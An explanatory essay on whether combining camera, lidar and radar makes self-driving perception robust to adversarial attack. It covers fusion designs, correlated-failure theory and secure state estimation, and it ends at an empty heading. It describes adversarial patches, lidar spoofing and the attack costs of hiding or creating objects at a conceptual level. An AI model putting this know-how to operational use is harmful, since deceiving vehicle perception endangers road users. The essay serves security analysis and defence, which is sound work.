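# Whether multi-sensor fusion makes autonomous perception robust to adversarial attack

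## How self-driving vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar

A self-driving vehicle usually detects the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves). Sensor fusion combines the data from these sensors into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. The software that does this, the perception system, passes the estimate to a planner that chooses a path, and the planner passes the path to the controls that steer and brake. *SoK*, a review of attacks on perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), points out that each module relies on the output of the one before it. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner chooses a path as if the pedestrian were not there.

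The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) fitted its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that together they give a "redundant world view that no single sensor can replicate". Sensors combined this way are complementary when each supplies something the others lack, and redundant when two of them measure the same thing, so that one can correct the other. Only redundancy helps when an attacker deceives a sensor. For example, only a camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so neither lidar nor radar can detect a camera's mistake about it.

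### What each sensor measures

A camera records the red, green and blue light reaching each pixel. This captures the colour and texture that distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't measure depth directly, so a nearby child and a more distant adult can fill the same pixels. Software can estimate depth from context or from several views, though *SARFusion* (2026) notes that the ambiguity persists, especially for distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects. Cameras also do poorly in the dark.

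Lidar sends out infrared pulses and times their return. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates and a reflectance value, and together the points form a point cloud. Distances are accurate to centimetres by day or night, but the points carry little information about appearance and thin out quickly with range. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) counted as many as 12,000 lidar points on a labelled object 3 metres away and no more than about 100 at 80 metres.

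Radar compares the radio signal it sends with the echo to obtain range, and it obtains speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object causes. It works in darkness, rain and fog. Its returns are sparser still, up to 40 on an object at 10 metres and 10 at 50 metres in the same dataset, which is too coarse to show much of a person's shape. The cars that Caesar and colleagues drove had these sensors:

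| Sensor | Output | Readings per second | Stated range | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1600 × 900 colour image | 12 | none (no direct depth) | none |
| Lidar | up to 1.4 million points a second | 20 | up to 70 m | ±2 cm in distance |
| Radar | range and speed of returns | 13 | up to 250 m | ±0.1 km/h in speed |

Sources disagree about how well lidar works in bad weather. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) rates it "poor" in a comparison table, the same as cameras, but describes it in the text as reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog. The table is probably closer to the truth for ordinary units. Waymo (2026) reports redesigning its lidar to penetrate weather and road spray, which it would have had little reason to do if these conditions did not impair lidar.

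### From a lidar point to a pixel

Before software can combine a point cloud with an image, it has to work out which point belongs to which pixel. Calibration supplies the answer. Engineers measure where the lidar and the camera sit relative to each other, and store the result as a matrix that converts a point from the lidar's coordinates into the camera's: x metres to the right, y metres down, z metres ahead. The software then divides by depth and scales by the focal length f, expressed in pixels:

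u = f · x / z + c₁  and  v = f · y / z + c₂

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, and c₁ and c₂ mark the centre of the image.

A front camera in nuScenes has a 70-degree field of view across 1,600 pixels, which gives a focal length f of about 1,140 pixels. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, their lidar points land near column 800 + 1,140 × 2/20 = 914 of the image. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall covers about 97 rows.

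Projecting a point onto a camera image divides its horizontal and vertical offsets by its depth, so the image does not record distance. A point 4 metres to the right at a depth of 40 metres lands in the same column as one 2 metres to the right at 20 metres. Each pixel therefore matches a ray of possible positions. A rectangle drawn around a pedestrian matches a widening pyramid of space called a frustum, and a single image cannot determine where in that frustum the person stands.

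Even a one-degree calibration error shifts the points by about 20 pixels, when a pedestrian half a metre wide is only 29 pixels across. Timing errors have a similar effect, so the nuScenes cars triggered each camera when the lidar swept past the centre of its view.

### One pedestrian through four designs

All four designs perform object detection. They output a list of boxes around objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the detector's output supports the box more strongly, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold.

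**Early fusion** combines raw or lightly processed data before a network extracts features. The software projects each lidar point onto the camera image and adds the red, green and blue values of the matching pixel, so a point with four values (three coordinates and reflectance) now has seven. One network processes the coloured points and can learn from all the raw data, but *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) lists sensitivity to misalignment and sensor failure among the drawbacks.

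**Deep fusion** gives each sensor its own network layers and joins the learned features, which are lists of numbers that respond to patterns such as an outline or a limb. Many systems project both sets of features onto a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the scene. The cell where the pedestrian stands then holds camera features beside lidar features, and further layers turn the pair into one box. Other systems skip the geometric alignment and use cross-attention, which computes how much weight each candidate object should give to each image feature. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes this feature-level fusion as the main approach in current models. A deep-fusion system need not produce separate camera and lidar detections, so there may be no disagreement between them to inspect.

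In **late fusion**, each sensor's data goes through its own detector before the results are combined. The camera's detector might output a 2D box labelled "pedestrian, 0.9", and the lidar's detector a 3D box labelled "pedestrian, 0.6". The software projects the 3D box onto the image and computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If it is above a set threshold, the software treats the two boxes as the same pedestrian.

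Fusion rules must handle bounding boxes that only one sensor reports. Keeping every such box lets one sensor's false detection add an object that isn't there, while requiring agreement lets one sensor's missed detection remove a real pedestrian. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found hand-written matching and priority rules of this kind in the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Such rules are easier to debug than a neural network, but according to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), matching happens after the detectors have discarded the underlying data.

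**Cascaded fusion** uses the sensors in sequence. The camera's detector draws a rectangle around a pedestrian, the software extends that rectangle into a frustum, and a lidar network fits a 3D box using only the points inside. This greatly reduces the search. But if the camera's detector misses the pedestrian, the lidar network never receives the pedestrian's points, however clear they are. By contrast, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), networks with parallel designs (early, deep and late fusion) can still work with one branch cut off, after suitable adjustment.

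Papers do not use these labels consistently. *PointPainting* (2019) calls its method, which marks lidar points with the output of an image network, "sequential fusion"; Huang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception*, classify it as early fusion. Cheng and colleagues also use "early" for feature-level fusion. Khan and colleagues define early fusion as combining data before feature extraction, but then give a formula that joins the outputs of two feature extractors. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, label one depth-estimation model "late" although it joins camera and radar features after separate encoders, which is deep fusion in the sense used here. A claim that "early fusion is safer" therefore means little unless one knows where the tested system combines its sensor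 streams, and from here on the labels refer to that point.

### Datasets and scores

Three public collections of driving data dominate the research:

- KITTI (2012), recorded in Karlsruhe, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images with matching lidar scans, and labels only objects in the front view.
- nuScenes (2019) has 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with cameras, lidar and radar covering the full circle.
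- The Waymo Open Dataset (2019) has 1,150 twenty-second scenes from five lidars and five cameras, without radar.

All three record ordinary traffic, so a researcher who uses them has to add the attack afterwards.

Benchmarks score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. Waymo's *3d detection* requires an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists to count a match. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. Shifting a box by 0.6 metres along a car 4.5 metres long leaves an IoU of 0.76, but the same shift reduces it to zero for a pedestrian 0.6 metres across. Caesar and colleagues therefore count a match when the centres of the two boxes are close enough together on the ground.

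Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots one against the other, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over object classes. nuScenes also averages over four matching distances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

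mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) · Σ AP(c, d), summed over every class c in C and every distance d in D

With ten classes, the score is an average of 40 numbers. An attack that erased one pedestrian and changed nothing else would barely change that average, even though the missed detection is what matters for the pedestrian's safety. Attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, captures such cases. However, the rates are hard to compare across studies because each study uses its own goal and unit. Causing a missed detection in a single frame is much easier than causing a collision at the end of a drive.

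### How researchers describe attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained network gives a wrong output. The usual method turns training around: the attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input. For an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to mislead a detector, Cheng and colleagues write the altered image as

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

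where x is the original image, p the pattern, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and M a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. A computer runs x′ and the untouched lidar data through the fusion network, measures how far the detection scores are from zero, and changes p slightly to bring them down. It repeats this, typically thousands of times. Because the lidar data stay as they were, this is a single-sensor attack; a joint attack changes two or more modalities, meaning kinds of sensor data, together.

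The example above is a hiding attack, which makes the system miss a real object. A creation attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a third outcome, translation, in which the system reports a real object in the wrong place. Placing a car 20 metres too far away may be as dangerous as missing it.

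Computing a patch this way requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's internal parameters. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could get this access by buying or renting a vehicle and reverse-engineering its software, or by choosing a target that runs open-source code. Hallyburton and colleagues instead assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the perception software and knows only roughly where other vehicles are.

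Digital attacks edit recorded data and can change any pixel or point. Physical attacks have to work through the sensor, at changing distances and angles and in changing light. A sticker changes an object's texture but not its shape, so it hardly affects lidar. Attackers commonly target lidar by spoofing, which means sending a false signal into the sensor. A light detector picks up the vehicle's pulse and a laser returns a forged echo, with each extra 100 nanoseconds of delay adding 15 metres to the apparent distance. Some tests fall between digital and physical. For example, Cheng and colleagues photographed a real patch from a tripod on a closed road, then inserted the photographs into nuScenes frames whose lidar data came from elsewhere. This tests whether the pattern survives printing and photography, but not how a moving car would respond.

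### The assumption under test

Engineers adopted sensor fusion to improve accuracy and to cope with bad conditions. Waymo, for example, describes lidar and radar as redundancy for when a camera's view is limited. Security researchers have extended the idea to deliberate deception. Cao and colleagues argue that if an attacker does not or cannot corrupt every source at once, there always exists a possible fusion algorithm that relies on the uncorrupted source to detect or prevent the attack. The assumption that the sensors will not all fail together depends on their being independent. The argument also establishes only that such an algorithm could exist, not that any vehicle runs one, and the algorithm would need some way to tell which source to trust.

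"Fusion makes perception robust" can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that fusion makes attacks harder by requiring more equipment, knowledge or precision. A stronger claim is that fusion defeats attacks on a single sensor. A successful attack through one sensor disproves this claim for the system attacked, but doesn't disprove the weaker one. The strongest claim is that fusion defeats any physical attack, including a single object whose shape misleads camera and lidar at the same time.

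## Does having different sensors make joint failure unlikely?

The usual argument for redundancy rests on multiplying small probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, describes a vehicle with two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, either of which could drive the car alone. Weast puts the chance that a human driver causes an injury accident in an hour of driving at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If each channel were only that good and the two failed independently, the probability of both failing would be (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 50,000 times lower than the human driver's. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, likewise claims that the chance of its camera and radar-lidar subsystems both missing a critical object is the product of their separate chances.

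The conclusion needs three premises:

- Each channel rarely fails.
- The failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one channel leaves the chance of a failure in the other unchanged.
- The vehicle fails only when both channels do.

Independence matters commercially because it would let a company test each channel separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate how much test driving it takes to show that a system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Under their most lenient safety target, two independent channels need roughly 29,000 times less data than a single system. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the requirement for independent channels at tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of hundreds of millions.

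It is plausible that each channel rarely fails in ordinary traffic. Weast's target is one failure per 10,000 hours for each channel, and he estimates that 100 vehicles could demonstrate it within a few months. He counts only failures that would stop the car from driving safely, which excludes overlooking something 50 metres off the road. But a failure rate is an average over the scenes that cars encounter. A channel that almost never fails on a clear afternoon may fail often in freezing fog, and this variation undermines independence.

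### Why hard scenes cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for NASA. They considered programs that different people write separately to the same specification, with a majority vote deciding the output. Let θ(x) be the proportion of such programs that fail on input x, so that θ measures how difficult x is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

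P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never meet will therefore still produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

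Suppose 1% of traffic scenes are hard, and each of two channels misses the pedestrian in half of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each channel then misses 0.5% of pedestrians. If misses were independent across scenes, both channels would miss 0.005² = 0.0025% of pedestrians. They actually both miss 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, a hundred times as many. The channels share no wiring, code or faulty part, and they fail independently within any one hard scene, so they fail together this often only because the same scenes are hard for both.

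Making failures rarer does not remove the effect. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented distribution in which about 99% of inputs caused no failures and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program failed on two in 10,000 inputs. It took 17 programs to bring the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

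### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real programs behave this way. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared every result with the output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

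Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would lead to about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that prediction. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, about two would have coincided, but 325 did. Some of the causes were ordinary oversights. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every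 time the second did.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They conclude that redundancy may help less than we would expect if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

### Do different sensors restore independence?

The 27 programs all received identical input, whereas a camera and a lidar record different things about the same scene, which could make their errors less alike. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on a small scale with image-classifying neural networks. Networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights still made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two channels each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 implies that they fail together about 0.6% of the time (0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99),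 compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

They then imitated different sensors by giving each network a different flat projection of a three-dimensional handwritten digit, with up to five projections. This lowered the correlation more efficiently than the other methods, but not enough to achieve the promised reduction in test data. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Digits are very different from traffic scenes, and five views of one digit have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo, so these results may underestimate the benefit of using different real sensors.

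There is a good theoretical case for diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and showed that the difference in method lowers the probability of joint failure. In this more general setting each channel has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write the result for two channels A and B as

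P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if scenes that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the two channels then fail together less often than independent channels would. For example, if a camera misses half the pedestrians in the darkest 1% of scenes, a lidar misses half in a different 1%, and neither misses any elsewhere, the two never fail together.

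Sensors that rely on different physics can fail in different conditions or in different ways. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye observe that bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects cause radar errors but are unlikely to affect cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the camera will miss objects, while the lidar will report "ghosts", objects that are not there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air.

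Having different sensors protects against only some joint failures. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list weakened signals as well as scattering among the effects of fog and rain on lidar, and lidar misses an object if the return is weak enough. Their review also covers miscalibration, software errors, poor synchronisation between sensors and combinations of faults. Using sensors with different physics does not protect against a wrong calibration matrix that both channels use. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

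Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not actually assume full independence. They assume that any two subsystems err together with probability at most c × p², where p is the largest error rate of a single subsystem and c is a constant. For three subsystems and a majority vote, they prove that

P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6 × c × p²

From this they conclude that around 10⁵ test examples per subsystem are enough to support an error rate of 10⁻⁹. But if p is 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below 10⁻⁹ only if c is below about 1.7. In the example with 1% hard scenes, c was 100. Testing the subsystems separately cannot establish c, because c depends on how often they fail together.

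### An attacker who chooses the hard scene

All the figures so far leave the choice of scene to chance. With P(x) as the probability of meeting scene x, the chance that both channels fail is the average

Σ P(x) × θ_A(x) × θ_B(x)

Instead of facing an average scene, an attacker can look for the one that makes θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) largest among those they can create. In the example above, they would set up one of the hard scenes, where both channels miss the pedestrian together 25% of the time. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.0025%, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. If the attacker can try ten such scenes, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

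The scene that suits an attacker may also never occur in normal traffic. If the scene contains a computed adversarial pattern, P(x) is practically zero, so failures on it add almost nothing to the measured failure rate. A fleet could therefore drive for years without a joint failure and still be easy to attack.

Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend the use of probability in security, because the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and probability is the proper way to express that uncertainty. But they accept that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. An estimate for the next unknown attack is therefore of little use for predicting what happens once a working method has spread.

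When an attacker causes the failures, the effort required is often a more useful measure than how frequently they occur. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, treat "adversary effort" as the security counterpart of time to failure in reliability engineering. They analysed a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels and a two-out-of-three vote, and measured effort by the number of encryption keys an attacker has to try. An attacker must break two channels to forge a command that wins the vote but only one to eavesdrop, so adding channels makes eavesdropping easier. Whether redundancy helps depends on what the attacker wants, and the same is true of perception.

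### How the decision rule sets the price

In late fusion, the rule for objects that only some of the sensors report determines how many sensors an attacker must deceive:

| Rule for reporting an object | To hide a real object | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must confirm it | deceive either sensor | deceive both |
| Either sensor suffices | deceive both | deceive either sensor |
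| Two of three sensors must confirm it | deceive two | deceive two |

The multiplication argument assumes that a detection by either sensor is enough. In the running example, each channel misses 0.5% of pedestrians. If both must confirm a detection and their misses are independent, the system misses 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.0025 = 0.9975% of pedestrians, almost twice as many as one sensor alone.

Letting either sensor trigger braking on its own leads to more unnecessary braking. Driving Vision News, in *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, reports from a 2025 talk that unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger it. Weast regards false detections mainly as a matter of comfort, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that braking hard for no reason can be dangerous at high speed with a car behind.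 An attacker could cause such braking by deceiving whichever sensor is easiest to fool. If three sensors decide by majority vote, an attacker who controls only one of them can neither cause braking nor prevent it.

Deep fusion has no explicit rule of this kind. Training determines how strongly the output depends on each sensor, and that dependence can vary from scene to scene. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a model is only as robust as its most vulnerable sensor. If they are right, deep fusion responds to a hiding attack much as if both sensors had to confirm each object.

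### What it costs to deceive two sensors

Let h_C be the cost of the cheapest way to make the camera miss an object, and h_L the same for lidar. If both sensors must confirm, hiding the object costs the smaller of the two. If either suffices, the attacker has to defeat both, and the cost H lies within these limits:

max(h_C, h_L) ≤ H ≤ h_C + h_L

H, the least effort needed to defeat both sensors, is at least the effort needed to defeat the harder one, because any attack that defeats both also defeats that one. H is at most the sum of the efforts needed to defeat each sensor separately, because the attacker can carry out the easiest attack on each at the same time, as long as the attacks don't interfere with each other and coordinating them takes no extra effort. H equals the sum when each attack affects only its own sensor. It is less than the sum when one object, such as a printed shape,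 misleads both the lidar and the camera.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar range for a group of internet servers. If every server has its own password, the effort needed to break into all of them grows roughly in proportion to their number. If they all run software with the same flaw, breaking into the others after the first takes minimal extra effort. And if one corrupted server can subvert the rest, the attacker needs to break into only one.

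Published comparisons of attack equipment are rough. Cheng and colleagues describe printed adversarial patches as affordable and easy to deploy. Spoofing a lidar takes photodiodes and laser diodes, and making an object with a computed shape has required an industrial-grade 3D printer. Attackers need more than equipment, though, and the white-box access that Cheng and colleagues' patches require may be harder to get than a laser. A pattern takes a lot of computation the first time but is then easy to reprint, while someone has to aim a laser at each new target.

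Suppose deceiving a car's camera takes 1 unit of effort and deceiving its lidar takes 10. If the car uses lidar alone, an attacker needs 10 units to hide an object. Adding the camera raises this to at most 11 if a detection by either sensor is enough, but lowers it to 1 if both must detect the object. Fusion can therefore make a car easier to attack than it would be with its best sensor alone. It makes the attack much harder only when the two sensors take similar effort to deceive and no single object can deceive both.

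### When diversity does hold an attacker back

Two channels will rarely fail together by chance if scenes that are hard for both are rare. An attacker can seek them out, so protection against attack requires that no such scenes exist, or at least that they be too difficult to create. Littlewood and Strigini call the most ambitious approach "tailored diversity", in which the designer learns what each layer tends to miss and picks another that is strongest there. Radar is a natural candidate to pair with a camera because a colour change that confuses the camera does not alter the radar echo. However, adding radar protects the vehicle from an attack that hides an object only if the radar's detection alone is enough to make the vehicle brake.

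Weast stresses that both channels must also fail at exactly the same time. How much this helps the defender depends on how long failures last. If each channel fails independently at a rate of λ per hour and each failure lasts τ hours, the failures overlap about 2λ²τ times an hour. If each channel fails once per 10,000 hours, failures lasting a second overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹² times an hour. Failures lasting ten hours, as mud on a lens might, overlap about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or 36,000 times as often.

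An attacker who uses separate signals against two sensors must coordinate them. A forged lidar echo has to arrive within about 7 nanoseconds of the intended moment to place a point within a metre of the intended position, and the attacker must repeat it on every sweep. If the system requires both sensors to confirm a car, an attacker creating a false one must also keep the forged points aligned with the false car in the camera image as the vehicle moves. If detection by either sensor is enough, an attacker hiding a real car must fool both in the same frames, since a single frame in which one sensor detects the car may trigger braking. Coordination can therefore make a joint attack harder than the two separate attacks combined. It adds little difficulty to an attack that uses a patch or a shaped object, which stays in place and needs no synchronising.

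## What control theory proves about compromised sensors

Control engineers can analyse attacks without using probabilities. They assume an attacker can make up to s of a system's sensors report anything, and ask whether the full set of readings still determines the system's true state. The attacker knows the system, that state and the defence. The defender knows the limit s, but not which sensors the attacker controls. The theorems cover every choice of s sensors and every false reading, so they hold even when failures are correlated, unlike the argument that multiplies the sensors' failure probabilities.

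Engineers call this problem secure state estimation. The state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing.

### Sensors that all measure one number

Suppose two perfectly accurate sensors measure the distance to a parked car, and an attacker may control one of them. One reads 20 metres and the other 35. The defender can tell that something is wrong, but a car at 20 metres with a false second reading produces the same data as a car at 35 metres with a false first reading, so no algorithm can tell which reading is false. A third sensor lets the defender find the true distance. If the readings are 20, 20 and 35, the car must be at 20 metres, because a true distance of 35 would require two false readings and the attacker controls at most one sensor.

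Detecting s corrupted sensors takes s + 1 sensors in total. At least one of them is then intact, so if all the readings agree, they are correct. With only s sensors, the attacker could set them all to the same false value.

Correcting for s corrupted sensors requires 2s + 1 sensors in total. At least s + 1 of them are then intact and report the true value, while at most s can report the same false value. With only 2s sensors, the attacker can force a tie. If two sensors are corrupted, detection therefore requires three sensors in total and correction requires five.

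### Sensors that measure different things

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this counting to systems that change over time and whose sensors measure different quantities. Their model is

x(t+1) = A x(t)  and  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The list y(t) holds the readings of p sensors, and each row of C describes how one sensor's reading depends on the state when there is no attack. The attack e(t) is sparse, meaning it is zero except at the sensors the attacker controls, of which there are at most s. At those sensors it can be arbitrarily large. The set of attacked sensors stays the same throughout, on the grounds that seizing a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the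 state.

When one car follows another, the state can be defined as the distance between them and the rate at which that distance changes. A distance sensor provides both, since two successive readings give the rate. A speed sensor provides only the rate, however long it runs. Control theory therefore calls the state observable from the distance sensor but not from the speed sensor.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that T steps of data determine the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if, for every nonzero z,

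|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2s

where supp lists the positions at which a vector is not zero. One can read z as the difference between two candidate states. The left-hand side then counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between them. If that count is 2s or less, the attacker can divide those sensors into two groups of at most s and make one group report the false state while the other goes on reporting the true one. Either group could be the corrupted one, as with the readings of 20 and 35 metres. If more than 2s sensors distinguish the two states, the wrong state can explain the data only if more than s sensors are corrupted, which the limit rules out.

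Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture: the state must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed. They call such a system 2s-sparse observable. This condition can be tested with a finite number of checks, whereas the condition above covers every possible z. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha (2015), in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, independently found an equivalent condition for continuous-time systems.

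Having 2s + 1 sensors is necessary but not always enough. Suppose a car measures the distance ahead with lidar and with radar, and radar also supplies the closing speed. If we count these as three sensors and let the attacker control one, the condition fails, because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed. If the attacker adds 15 metres to every lidar distance, the lidar and radar distances disagree, and the speed reading can't be used to tell which is correct. Adding another distance sensor would fix this, but adding more speed sensors would not.

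No system can tolerate corruption of half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all pairs of matrices A and C, the system can tolerate the maximum number below that limit, which is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ corrupted sensors, or one when there are three. "Almost all" means roughly that matrices with randomly chosen entries would qualify. Real sensors measure particular quantities, so their rows in C contain zeros, and the car with two distance sensors and one speed sensor does not reach the maximum.

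Collecting more than n steps of data never raises the number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. Even a constant false offset can be impossible to separate from the truth. According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), this happens whenever A has an eigenvalue of 1, meaning that some nonzero state, such as a constant gap between two cars, stays the same from step to step. The defender then needs a limit on the number of corrupted sensors even if the attacker never varies the offset.

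### Searching for the corrupted sensors

The theorems establish when the data determine the state, but the state must still be computed. The direct method goes through every set of up to s sensors, discards their readings and checks whether a single state explains all the rest. With three sensors and at most one corrupted, there are four cases to check, because either none is corrupted or one of the three is. With 23 sensors, the number on Waymo's sixth-generation system, and up to 11 corrupted, there are 4,194,304 cases.

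Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Even checking whether a system is sparse observable is hard in a similar sense. But they also find an efficient method for systems in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue of A (roughly, each basic pattern of motion). The sensors can differ from one eigenvalue to another.

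Satisfiability solvers, programs that look for true-or-false assignments consistent with a set of logical rules, can shorten the search for intact sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) uses one to choose a set of sensors to treat as intact. A second program looks for a state that fits all the readings from that set. If it finds none, it identifies a small group of sensors in the set that cannot all be intact, and the solver rules out every other set that contains the whole group.

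Such a group needs at most p − 2s + 1 sensors. With 11 of 23 sensors corrupted, the groups are pairs and the search takes at most 253 rounds. The formula does not guarantee a saving for every s. With only five of the 23 corrupted, it allows up to 817,190 rounds, while checking every set takes 44,552. In simulations, however, Shoukry and colleagues found their method about ten times faster than the alternatives.

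Fawzi and colleagues avoid the search by finding the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies rather than the number of corrupted sensors, which is a much easier calculation. When all the sensors measure one number, this gives the median, and the median of 2s + 1 readings is correct. In other systems it can fail where the exact search would succeed, and Shoukry and colleagues report examples. The exact search is still practical for a car that treats its cameras, lidars and radars as three sensors, because there are only four cases to check.

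### How noise weakens the guarantee

Real sensor readings never agree exactly. Shoukry and colleagues assume that the noise has a known maximum size, and they accept a sensor as intact if the proposed state explains its readings to within that maximum. An attack that changes a reading by about as much as the noise does can then pass the test. Setting the threshold is also a compromise. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) points out that catching every attack often conflicts with avoiding false alarms.

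*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error such an attack can cause in the state estimate. If any p − 2s intact sensors locate the state to within a ball of radius δ, every estimate that passes the paper's consistency test lies within 4δ of the true state. This is because the sensors behind an accepted estimate include at least p − 2s intact ones. The ball from those intact sensors contains the true state and overlaps the ball around the accepted estimate, and two points in overlapping balls of radius δ are at most 4δ apart.

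If δ is half a metre, the guarantee allows an error of up to 2 metres, about the width of a car. The attacker cannot push the error past this limit with larger false readings, but an error of that size could still make the system locate a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road.

### Fusing intervals

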